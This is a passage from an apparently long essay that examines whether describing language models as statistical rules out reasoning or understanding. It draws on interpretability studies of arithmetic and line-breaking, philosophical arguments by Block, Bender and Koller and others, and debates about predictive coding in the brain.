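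But Nikankin and colleagues argue that circular patterns like the helix are only part of a mechanism that also handles subtraction, multiplication and division. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix worked well for subtraction, but a standard summary of the model's states that doesn't assume circles did better on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B than for the other two models.

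A bag of heuristics isn't "statistical" in the sense that the mechanism reading requires. A range heuristic depends on the size of the answer, not on which tokens occur together, and it applies to thousands of problems, including many that the model never saw. About half a million additions of whole numbers have an answer of at most 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues needed only 3,200 neurons to account for most of Llama's performance on them, so the network can't have a separate neuron for each sum.

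The label "statistical" fits better in a looser sense. The heuristics are partial and sometimes unreliable, and the model adds up their support much as a forecaster weighs uncertain clues. The mechanism is therefore approximate, which helps explain errors that no calculator would make. In this sense "statistical" correctly describes the model's algorithm, but it does not mean that the model remembers which numbers tend to follow "226 − 68 =".

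### Adding months

A mechanism that serves several tasks is hard to explain as a set of associations between words. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February, even though it represents the months in a circle and could in principle find the answer by going halfway round.

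Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The model uses the same neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months and other cycles. Separate groups of them handle circles of different periods. For 6 + 8, they produce the positions for 0, 4 and 4 on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10, which are the remainders when 14 is divided by each period. If the model were using a stored association between "August", "six" and "February", it would not need to compute 14.

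The researchers also changed the sum inside the model while it answered a question about months, and the month in the answer changed with it. A post about the same research by the interpretability company Goodfire, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, reports that they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to do this. The experiment shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that the model relies on them alone in ordinary use.

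### A chain of steps beside a shortcut

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a study by Anthropic researchers, examines addition in the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku as one of many cases. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) groups this work with studies that found structured mechanisms, such as separate pathways for particular digits or positions, and contrasts it with the heuristics account. It concludes that the field still has no unified explanation of how language models do arithmetic.

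Another case shows that a stored association and a chain of steps can operate side by side. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

To find out, Lindsey and colleagues built a more interpretable replacement for parts of the network. It uses features, components that are active only occasionally and often correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas. In the replacement, the Dallas features activated the Texas features, which combined with features for "capital" to favour "Austin".

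Lindsey and colleagues then intervened on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". So the model uses an intermediate representation of the state. But they also found a shortcut operating alongside the two steps. A single answer can therefore depend on both kinds of process, and the mechanism reading may be partly right about this prompt.

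### Where does the line end?

Many old emails, legal rulings and scanned articles have lines of a fixed maximum width. To predict such text, a language model has to predict where each line will break. It receives only tokens, which don't directly show how many letters they contain, so it can't see the right-hand edge approaching as a person can. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026), an Anthropic study first published in October 2025, explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks.

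In one of their examples, lines may have up to 50 characters, and the current line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. The next word should be "aluminum", which with a space would bring the total to 51, so the line must break first. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", the total is only 46, and the model should continue on the same line. The right prediction depends on the width of the earlier lines, the length of the current line and the length of a word the model hasn't yet written.

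To determine whether the next word fits on the current line, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds up the lengths of the tokens already on it. It represents this count as a position along a twisting curve, which occupies about six dimensions of the network's internal state, and represents the line width along another curve. Some attention components rotate one curve against the other, so that they respond strongly when the count and the width differ by a certain amount. Several of these components, tuned to different amounts, together give an estimate of the space left. The model then combines this estimate with the length of the predicted next word. These two quantities lie in almost perpendicular directions, so a simple boundary separates the words that fit from the words that don't.

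Gurnee and colleagues checked that the model uses the count. Deleting the dimensions that hold it raised the loss sharply when the next token was a line break, and had little effect otherwise. When they replaced the count of 42 in the aluminum example with other counts, changing only the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. They also created the equivalent of visual illusions by inserting characters that disrupted the counting.

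This is hard to reconcile with the mechanism reading. The character count depends on every word in the line so far, and two lines with no words in common can have the same count. Claude adapted to line widths from 15 to 150 characters, usually by the third line. The task is only to predict the next token, so the model learned to count, compare and subtract because doing so improves prediction.

The counting isn't exact. When the researchers estimated the count from the model's early layers, they were typically off by about five characters. The geometry may also apply only to ordinary line lengths. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that an idealised helix explained 69% of the variation in one model's internal states for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% when the range extended to 300. This doesn't prove that the model stops counting beyond 150.

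### Rules for invented languages

Behavioural tests can also use tasks where surface statistics favour a wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models in plain English, without examples of correct output. They designed the rules so that correct answers would look very unlike ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama base model, and Qwen with and without written reasoning, counting the two versions of Qwen as separate models. Each of the five models produced 50 outputs per rule.

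One group of tests used letter pairs that are rare in English. Some prompts listed the pairs but asked for a story in English, while others presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. If seeing the pairs were enough to make a model repeat them, both prompts should have had similar effects. In GPT-4o's outputs, the listed pairs typically made up 0.2% of the letter pairs in the English stories and 57% in the invented-language stories. Llama's outputs did not differ reliably between the two prompts.

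Another group asked the models to add an irrelevant second verb, ending in "-qw", beside each main verb. When the prompt also said the added verb should be unrelated in meaning, the two verbs became less similar for every model.

The translation tasks were the most demanding. In one of them, the endings "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" mark the past, present and future in the first language, but the future, past and present in the second. A model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. All five models came closer to the correct translation than random strings did. In a harder version, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with written reasoning had a median score of 0.65, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen sometimes gave exactly the right answer.

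Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from the tasks and found only one, in unrelated contexts, so the models probably hadn't memorised the answers. They conclude that models can form abstractions based on meaning, and that this refutes the strong claim that token co-occurrence and similar surface patterns explain the models' behaviour. The translation results support this conclusion well for the models that succeeded. The story results are weaker evidence, because a request to use certain letters is often followed by text that uses them, and a model could learn this pattern with little understanding of the instruction.

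The failures are hard to interpret. OLMo and Llama may have relied on familiar patterns, but the harder translation task combines about 17 constraints, and many people would fail it too. Even models that could follow the rules performed worse as the required symbols became less familiar.

### Linear and hierarchical rules

Networks trained on the same data can learn different rules. To turn "The dog that can bark has slept" into a question, an English speaker moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, which gives "Has the dog that can bark slept?" This rule is hierarchical because it depends on how the sentence divides into clauses. A linear rule that moved the first auxiliary would wrongly give "Can the dog that bark has slept?" For a simple sentence such as "The dog can bark", both rules give the correct question.

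Futrell and Mahowald contrast two studies of this problem. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a linear rule. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their language models learned the hierarchical rule. Futrell and Mahowald compare this to Bayesian learning from indirect evidence, in which a learner can favour one rule over another without seeing sentences that directly decide between them.

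Researchers in both studies fitted a neural network to data, so both networks are statistical in the training sense, but only one learned the rule that English speakers use. The other learned a shallower rule, "move the first auxiliary". Even that rule goes beyond surface statistics in the strict sense, such as word counts, because it applies to a class of words rather than to particular strings.

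### How far do these results extend?

Line breaking seems to be a clear counterexample to the claim that language models work only by combining surface statistics, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. Models may still often rely on surface statistics, though. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successful cases reveal a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They call their examples a biased sample. Researchers may find it easier to recognise a tidy mechanism, such as a helix, than a large collection of unrelated associations, so published findings probably overstate how tidy models are.

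Researchers' categories can also affect what they find. Nikankin and colleagues defined their heuristic types by looking for patterns that people would recognise, and they acknowledge that the network may divide the computation differently.

Another limitation is that the models studied, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the publicly available models in the addition studies, date from 2021 to 2024. Their successors are far more capable and often write out their working, so they can solve in many steps what the older models had to do in one. Newer models may or may not use the same circles to add at each step.

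Even models of the same period probably add in different ways. In Llama 3, "226" is one token, but Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Google's Gemma 2 splits it into three separate digits. Gemma therefore needs some further procedure for combining the digits, and researchers who studied it might find something closer to the column addition that children learn at school.

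## Does a statistical description rule out reasoning or understanding?

A critic could accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters and that Llama adds numbers on circles, and still reply that this is only statistics, so the models don't reason or understand anything. In steps, the inference is:

1. A language model produces its output by a statistical process.
2. That is all it does.
3. A system that does nothing more than this cannot reason or understand.
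4. Therefore, a language model cannot reason or understand.

Premise 1 is true on several readings of "statistical". Premise 2 depends on what "all" means. Critics and defenders can both accept it if "all" means that every output comes from the statistical process. But if "all" means that no other description of the process is true, the premise assumes the conclusion, because it already rules out describing the process as reasoning. Whether the argument succeeds therefore depends on premise 3.

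On the output reading, premise 3 is false. A program could check arguments with a truth table and output its verdicts as probabilities, just as the calculator gives its answer a probability of 1, and it would still work by deduction. Kempt and Lavie write that language models remain incapable of valid deduction because their utterances are connected to probabilities and not to causal reasoning. The truth-table program shows that the probabilities alone don't rule out valid deduction.

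On the mechanism reading, premise 3 is much more plausible, because stitching together remembered strings seems a poor way to reason. But on this reading, premise 1 is false for at least some of what models do, such as predicting line breaks. The inference may seem convincing because people accept premise 1 on one reading and premise 3 on another.

### Hammers and strings

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this kind of mistake the Redescription Fallacy. The fallacy is to argue that a system can't model some mental capacity simply because its operations can also be described in less abstract, more deflating terms, such as statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token prediction. Their example is a piano, which is a collection of hammers that strike strings. It doesn't follow that a piano can't produce harmony. Harmony depends on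 which strings sound together, and the description leaves that out.

Millière and Buckner say such an argument is valid only if it comes with evidence that systems of the kind described inherently lack the capacity in question. An ordinary piano, for example, can't make a held note grow louder, because the hammer leaves the string as soon as it strikes it. This description of the piano includes the cause of the limitation.

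Chomsky's point about agreement between distant words is a valid argument of this kind against n-gram models. Saying that a transformer "multiplies matrices" doesn't support a similar conclusion, because it leaves out how the multiplications are combined.

Sweeping claims about what neural networks can't do have a mixed record. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks lack the structure to combine familiar parts systematically, as people do when they understand new sentences. In SCAN, a test from 2018, a network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, including commands that combine familiar words in new ways. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations. Millière and Buckner report that many transformers have since reached good or perfect accuracy on such tests, often with changes to their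 design or training data. The early failures were therefore evidence only about those particular networks. The later successes don't show whether the networks manipulate symbols, as Fodor thought people do, or use some other method.

### The String Statistics Strawman

Linguists disagree about a similar inference. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, argue that language models can serve as model systems for studying human language. The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with 25 commentaries and a response. In the response, Futrell and Mahowald describe an argument that they think lies behind many of the objections, which they call the String Statistics Strawman:

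1. Language is a formal system that generates sentences from underlying structures.
2. Language models, like Markov models, are statistical models trained on the surface statistics of strings.
3. Linguists have known since Chomsky's work of 1957 that surface statistics can't characterise such a system.
4. Therefore, language models don't model language in this sense.

Futrell and Mahowald reject the step from premises 2 and 3 to 4. A system trained on strings can represent more than strings, just as children learn to speak from sounds but represent more than sounds. Premise 2 also combines two claims, that language models train on strings and that they are "like Markov models". The first is true, but the second is true in the relevant sense only if language models store and combine string statistics, which is what premise 3 is about.

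*Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are useless for linguistics because they are probabilistic models of "flattened" strings of words, whereas the human mind builds hierarchical structures by a recursive procedure. The paper traces the approach to 1913, when Andrei Markov analysed the sequence of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. It concludes that a language model may quack like a duck but, "in its current probabilistic form, it can never be one".

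This does seem to be the argument that Futrell and Mahowald describe. The word "never" would be justified only if a system could not be both probabilistic and hierarchical, and a probabilistic context-free grammar is both.

Bolhuis and colleagues also argue on empirical grounds that children can't acquire "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on the linear order of words (for instance, a rule that puts "not" after the third word of every sentence), but that language models learn them just as well as real ones. Bowers and Mitchell (2025) review the literature in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* and reach a similar conclusion. They find that models often learn real and impossible languages equally well, and that the impossible languages that are hard for models to learn are simply more complex or random.

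Futrell and Mahowald reply that in a study they co-authored, every impossible variant was harder for models to learn than English. They add that in a 2003 experiment, people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. Bolhuis and colleagues cite the same experiment for its finding that a brain network involving Broca's area responded differently to the impossible languages.

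Whoever is right, this evidence is about whether models learn language as children do. A learner that can learn languages no child could might still understand English, so the evidence doesn't support premise 3 of the original inference.

### Is a mental explanation unnecessary, or impossible?

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine the inference as a claim about explanation. (Only the first author also worked on the paper about Play-Doh and WD-40.) They discuss arguments that try to debunk the idea that a model has mental states by pointing to how it was trained or how it works. A superfluity argument says that we don't need mental states to explain what the model does. An exclusion argument says that the model lacks something mental states require, so they can't be the explanation. Here is an example of each kind:

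| Basis of the argument | Superfluity | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It trained on many similar problems, so we needn't suppose that it reasons | It never learned language by communicating with anyone, so it can't understand |
| Mechanism or function | It predicts the next token, so we needn't suppose that it has beliefs | It multiplies matrices and has no body, so it can't feel pain |

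A superfluity argument works only if accepting the debunking explanation requires rejecting the mental one, and the debunking explanation is the better of the two.

Grzankowski and colleagues think it is harder than debunkers assume to show that two explanations compete. "Its transistors switched" and "it added the prices" both correctly explain a cash register's total. Similarly, "it predicted the next token" doesn't compete with "it reasoned" if predicting the token required reasoning. For example, a model might be given the text "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". The next word follows logically, but the model would be predicting the next token whether it drew the inference or remembered a famous example.

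Explaining an answer by memory does compete with explaining it by reasoning. In an old riddle, a car crash kills a father and injures his son, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. In 2024, a user reported that models still gave this answer when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. Someone who had worked out the answer would not have said this, so recall of the usual answer is the better explanation.

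But such a failure doesn't show that the model never reasons. Grzankowski and colleagues compare it to a mistake people make. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that the Ark was Noah's.

Debunkers usually claim that their explanation is better because it is simpler, with no mention of beliefs or reasoning. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that simplicity decides between explanations only if they are otherwise equally good. They discuss the Sally-Anne test, which psychologists use to check whether children can recognise a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look.

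If a model answers "in the basket" on a false-belief test, it may be able to represent false beliefs, in which case it should pass other versions of the test. Or it may be matching superficial patterns, in which case small changes to the story should confuse it. "It predicts the next token" is consistent with both explanations, and would be just as true if the model had answered "in the box". The alternative to the mental explanation is therefore a claim about the mechanism, in this case superficial pattern matching, which researchers can test.

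Grzankowski and colleagues go a little too far when they say that descriptions such as next-token prediction explain everything in retrospect and predict nothing. Ku and colleagues derive a prediction from the training objective, that models will do better on probable answers. But this prediction can't be used to determine whether a model that gets an answer right has reasoned.

An argument that language models lack a mental state has to name a condition the state requires and show that models don't meet it. Both steps can be difficult. Bender and colleagues argue that models never learned by sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model might learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what they write, or when training rewards it for text that people prefer. For pain, the first step is the difficult one, because chatbots have no bodies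 but cognitive scientists disagree about whether pain requires one.

Grzankowski and colleagues call the prospects for exclusion arguments "bleak", which seems too strong. An argument that identifies a necessary condition for understanding does not rest on confusing two levels of description, and people can examine the condition on its merits. Both sides face the difficulty, since anyone who claims that a model does understand also needs a view of what understanding requires.

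### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known argument that good conversation doesn't prove intelligence comes from the philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block begins with the Turing test, in which a human judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He points out that judges are easily fooled. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist by looking for keywords, so "My father is afraid of everybody" might get the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

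Block therefore considers a stricter standard that doesn't depend on the judge. On this standard, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then imagines a machine that meets the standard for conversations of up to, say, an hour. Its programmers write down every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible. Whenever the judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and types the next line.

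Nobody could build this machine, because even if the judge had only 1,000 possible remarks at each of 20 turns, the programmers would have to prepare for 10⁶⁰ sequences. But the machine seems possible in principle, and its programmers would have done all the thinking in advance. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the information processing that produces it, a view he calls psychologism.

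Millière and Buckner report a consensus among philosophers that such a system would not be intelligent. One dissenting paper, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence. If that is right, a sufficiently good behavioural test might still be enough.

Block's argument is a strong objection to the view that fluent conversation proves understanding. Block makes a claim about the algorithm and explains why the algorithm matters, so he doesn't confuse levels. But his argument doesn't support premise 3, because his machine contains no probabilities and wasn't fitted to data. The machine lacks intelligence because it retrieves every reply ready-made, so the question for language models is how much they do the same.

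Language models could quite often answer by retrieving memorised answers. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which neural networks memorised millions of examples with random labels, where there was no rule to learn. The training data may also contain the questions that researchers use to test a model. Millière and Buckner therefore propose treating Block-style lookup as the null hypothesis, to be assumed until evidence refutes it. They argue that the evidence does refute it as a general account, because models can blend patterns flexibly to produce new text. But retrieval may still explain all or part of a particular answer, as with the shortcut from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found.

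### The octopus on the cable

A different reply needs no claim about the algorithm at all. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. By form they mean anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or sounds. By meaning they mean a relation between expressions and what people use them to communicate:

M ⊆ E × I

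Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents people can use them to convey, and understanding as recovering the intent from the expression. An intent usually concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, wants a window opened. Training text contains the expressions without the intents, so Bender and Koller argue that it doesn't provide enough information to learn the relation between them.

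They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies, but it never sees the islands. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It manages small talk well, but when A sends instructions for a new invention, a coconut catapult, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said this in similar exchanges. When a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help because it has never been able to connect "stick" or "bear" with anything.

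Since the octopus can be as intelligent as we like, this argument would apply equally to a model that counted word pairs and to one that built elaborate hierarchical structures. If the argument is sound, it rules out understanding without confusing levels of description, but it has other weaknesses.

One claim is that the octopus would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants can give usable advice about bears, so this kind of question no longer exposes the supposed gap. That doesn't cleanly refute the claim, because the web contains plenty of such advice and assistants receive training beyond text prediction. A defender of the models can also argue that people's intents influence what they write, so a good predictor might infer many intents from text.

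Bender and Koller could answer that even perfect replies would not amount to understanding without a link to things outside language. No conversational test could refute this, because it follows from their definition of understanding. Someone who thinks understanding consists in using words correctly and drawing the right conclusions from them will reject that definition.

Bender and Koller also define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, so their argument doesn't cover many current assistants. They discuss a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any examples of what the programs output. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. A model that writes programs during post-training, and is rewarded when they pass tests, gets information about that function. For such a model, the premise that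 training gives no access to meaning is false for programs, though it may still be true for physical objects such as coconuts.

The argument also applies much more to understanding than to reasoning. The octopus might draw valid conclusions from sentences even if it can't tell what they are about. Kempt and Lavie defend a similar position about models that write out intermediate steps. They call this "simulated reasoning" and argue that it is a form of reasoning, because a model can try one approach, detect an error in its own text and try another. They also cite Merrill and Sabharwal's (2024) result that transformers can solve a larger class of problems if they write intermediate steps than if they answer at once.

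Kempt and Lavie think "stochastic parrot" described earlier models well but does not fit these, which gain information from what they have written. They still think that these models lack grounding and common sense, and that this makes their reasoning brittle. On their view, premise 3 is false of reasoning even if Bender and Koller are right about understanding.

### Sharks, dolphins and aliens

In *Are Language Models Models?*, another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Resnik (2026) denies that language models are good models of human language processing at any of Marr's levels. He requires a model to have parts and relations that correspond to those in the thing it models.

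He thinks the mismatch is obvious at the implementation level, because researchers in the tradition behind these networks gave up imitating biology so that they could optimise performance.

At the algorithmic level, Futrell and Mahowald expect some similarity because systems that solve the same hard problem tend to arrive at similar mechanisms. Resnik gives counterexamples. Sharks and dolphins face similar problems in catching prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. Two programs can also calculate the same Fibonacci number in different ways. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence is the sum of the previous two. One program starts with the first two numbers and reaches the thirtieth after 28 additions. A simple recursive program calls itself to find the two previous numbers, does the same for each of those, and makes more than 1.6 million calls to get the same answer.

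At the computational level, Resnik suspects that evolution produced a collection of specialised parts rather than one uniform computation. Even if a model matched people's use of language, someone would still have to explain how a brain could carry out the computation in real time.

He then imagines two aliens who read nearly everything ever written, become superb conversationalists and let scientists examine their brains. He asks why anyone would expect those brains to use the same mechanisms as human ones. He uses the term "argument from amazingness" for the assumption that a system that does something so human so well must work in a human way.

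Futrell and Mahowald accept the comparison but expect to learn more from the aliens. Dolphin scientists given sharks to study would have to reconsider what catching prey requires, even if the mechanisms differed. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?* that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language even if they don't reveal its mechanisms. Part of this dispute is therefore about how much a model must have in common with what it models.

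Resnik's argument doesn't confuse Marr's levels, and it gives a good reason not to infer human mechanisms from human-sounding text. But a system can work differently from a person and still reason. Block gives the example of Martians who talk, trade and publish in scientific journals as people do, but with very different psychological mechanisms. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. Resnik doesn't claim that a different mechanism rules out intelligence. His conclusion is about models of human cognition, and he recommends language models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is to a reader.

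### What would a positive case need?

Rejecting premise 3 doesn't show that any model understands anything, just as refuting the argument about hammers and strings doesn't show that a particular piano is in tune.

Futrell and Mahowald say that the fluency of current models makes it hard to deny that the models have any understanding of language. Their criticism of the strawman doesn't require a claim this strong, and Block's machine would be just as fluent. Their better evidence is that researchers have found hierarchical structure inside models and changed the models' output by intervening on that structure. This supports the claim that models have learned a good deal of grammar, but it doesn't settle whether they understand language in Bender and Koller's sense.

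Grzankowski and colleagues defend a limited positive view they call modest inflationism. They think people's willingness to attribute mental states to chatbots is some evidence that chatbots have them, though further findings could overturn it. They apply this view mainly to mental states with few theoretical requirements. On one undemanding account, which they take from Fodor, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being the case and has the right effects on a system's other states and behaviour. They are much more cautious about consciousness.

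By this standard, the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a promising start, because they represent something and replacing them changes the model's answer. To count as part of a belief that Dallas is in Texas, they would also have to influence the model's responses appropriately in other tasks, such as planning a route or correcting someone who places Dallas in Oklahoma. Replacing them in one kind of prompt doesn't show that they do.

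## Would the same description apply to human brains?

Defenders of language models often answer the label "just a next-token predictor" by saying that brains are prediction machines too. People still reason and understand, they argue, so being a prediction machine can't rule out either. This parity argument has a weak version that is almost certainly true and a strong version that depends on disputed neuroscience.

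Probability theory alone shows that the weak version applies to human brains. A person asked "How are you?" is more likely to answer "Fine" than "Goodbye". Whatever happens in the brain, each possible next word has some probability given everything the person has heard and said so far. Futrell and Mahowald make a similar point to linguists who dismiss language models as probabilistic, remarking that the brain is probabilistic too.

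Nearly everything that behaves in some way has a distribution of this kind, including dice and cash registers, so the weak version tells us very little about people. It also hides a small difference, though only in the last step of producing a word, where models output probabilities and people don't. A language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a researcher can read those numbers, whereas a person says one word, and nobody can rerun the conversation to find out how often they would have said a different one.

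According to the strong version, brains learn by predicting their sensory input, much as language models learn by predicting text. If true, this would be a substantial similarity.

### Evolution, learning and thought

Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, states the strong version clearly. The journalist Kelsey Piper had written that post-training makes models more than next-token predictors, and some of her readers objected that it only adds layers to a machine that still runs on prediction. Alexander replies that they confuse levels. Where a language model is a next-token predictor, he argues, a person is a predictor of the next "sense-datum", and where a person isn't a predictor, the model isn't one either. His comparison looks roughly like this:

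| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What designed the learner | Evolution, which favoured survival and reproduction | Companies, which want profit |
| How the learner learns | By predicting the next sense-datum | By predicting the next token |
| What happens when it solves a problem | Ordinary thinking, such as carrying the one | Ordinary thinking, probably with a model of the world |
| What lies underneath | Strange geometry, such as the doughnut-shaped patterns in cells that track location | Strange geometry, such as the curves that Claude uses to predict line breaks |

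Evolution shaped people through survival and reproduction, but somebody doing a maths problem isn't thinking about sex, or even about how a correct answer will lead to good grades, a good job and eventually children. Alexander also mentions a monk who swears an oath of celibacy with a brain that evolution optimised for reproduction. A process can select for one thing and produce a system that does something else at any given moment.

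The essay's distinction between a learning process and the network it produces is convincing, and it relies on the theory of evolution rather than neuroscience. If we can't infer from natural selection that people think only about reproduction, we can't infer from pretraining that a model's internal steps consist only of guesses about tokens.

The claim that both kinds of system then do "good, normal" thinking is less well supported. Alexander's example is arithmetic, where a person remembers the order of operations and carries digits. The publicly available models in the addition studies did neither when they answered in one step, and relied on circular representations of numbers and many partial heuristics. The evolutionary comparison is consistent with these methods, but it would also be consistent with a model that had memorised every sum, because a process that rewards good predictions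 also rewards memorisation. Alexander accepts that the algorithms of people and models will differ, and that some of the differences may matter.

He also says that people learn by prediction. In his simplified example, a child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". He calls predictive coding the most powerful of the brain's learning algorithms and a very close, though not exact, analogue of next-token prediction. Whether he is right depends on what predictive coding is.

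### Bayesian brains and predictive coding

Discussions of the predictive brain often group two theories together. According to the Bayesian brain hypothesis, the brain combines its expectations with sensory input, weighting each according to probability theory. According to predictive coding, a theory of how brain circuits are arranged, areas further from the senses send predictions to areas nearer the senses, which send back only the errors, the part of their activity that the predictions missed.

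Suppose you are judging how far away a parked car is in fog. Experience suggests 10 metres, with a variance of 4, and the blurry image suggests 16 metres, with a variance of 8. (A larger variance means a less reliable estimate.) If both uncertainties are bell-shaped, Bayes' rule weights each number by one over its variance:

(10/4 + 16/8) / (1/4 + 1/8) = 12 metres

A circuit could compute this weighted average directly, with its activity representing the estimate. A predictive-coding circuit would start with a guess of 10 metres and adjust it according to two errors. The image pulls the guess up with a strength of (16 − guess)/8, and experience pulls it down with a strength of (guess − 10)/4. At 12 metres both strengths are 0.5, so the guess stops changing. The two circuits reach the same answer by different steps, so a neuroscientist recording from them would see different activity.

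Aitchison and Lengyel (2017), in *With or without you*, conclude that predictive coding is an "algorithmic / representational motif", and that Bayesian inference is only one of the goals it can serve. Bayesian inference can use predictive coding or some other representation. The circuit that averages directly, for example, is Bayesian but doesn't use predictive coding. Video compression can use predictive coding without Bayesian inference. A program predicts each frame from the last and transmits only the differences, which saves capacity without any inference about what the pictures show.

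In Marr's terms, the Bayesian brain hypothesis is about the computational level and predictive coding is mainly about the algorithm, though not everyone keeps them separate. Fink and Zednik, in *Meeting in the Dark Room*, observe that Bayesian rational analysis, the study of what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the available evidence, answers only computational questions, whereas many theorists of predictive coding claim to answer questions at all three levels. Many writers link the two by saying that a brain organised by predictive coding can efficiently perform full Bayesian inference. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012), in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, ask whether this is loose shorthand for something false. Exact Bayesian inference can require an impractical amount of computation when many causes interact, so the claim needs a proof or at least a list of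 the conditions under which it holds.

The resemblance to next-token prediction is therefore looser than Alexander suggests. In the best-known model of predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard published in 1999, higher brain areas predict what lower areas are registering now, not what they will register next. Prediction errors slowly change connections, which is learning, but they also correct the brain's current estimate within a fraction of a second, as in the fog example. A language model in use has no counterpart to this fast correction, because nothing compares its predictions with a correct token while it writes. So if predictive coding is true, "prediction machine" describes a brain more fully than it describes a trained language model.

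Spaak (2021) proposes something closer to Alexander's picture. In most Bayesian theories, the brain infers the hidden causes of its input. Spaak argues that the brain's primary task is to track the probabilistic structure of the observations, without reference to hidden states. The two proposals may differ less than they seem to. In the even process, once a 0 has appeared, a perfect predictor keeps track of the hidden state, even if we describe it as tracking only the observations.

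Neuroscientists also disagree about how well the evidence supports predictive coding. People often treat a strong response when a stimulus first appears as a signature of the theory, because it looks like a large error that shrinks as the estimate improves. But *Bridging physiological and perceptual views of autism* points out that circuits which represent a quantity directly can produce the same response, so the two schemes are hard to tell apart in practice. Friston and Parr (2026) defend the theory in *The phantastic organ*. They trace it to Hermann von Helmholtz's nineteenth-century idea of perception as unconscious inference, say that some version of the idea "now dominates the neurosciences", and argue that it generates testable hypotheses about anatomy and physiology.

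### Can a Bayesian model be wrong?

A different objection to the Bayesian brain hypothesis is that it can fit too many results. In the fog example, a person who answers 12 metres is behaving optimally if the variance of their expectation is 4. But an answer of 14 is optimal if the variance is 16, and an answer of 11 is optimal if it is 1.6. Some variance makes each answer between 10 and 16 optimal, so researchers who choose the variance after seeing the answers can make the model fit any of them. They can test the model by measuring the variance first, for example from records of how far away cars on that road usually are.

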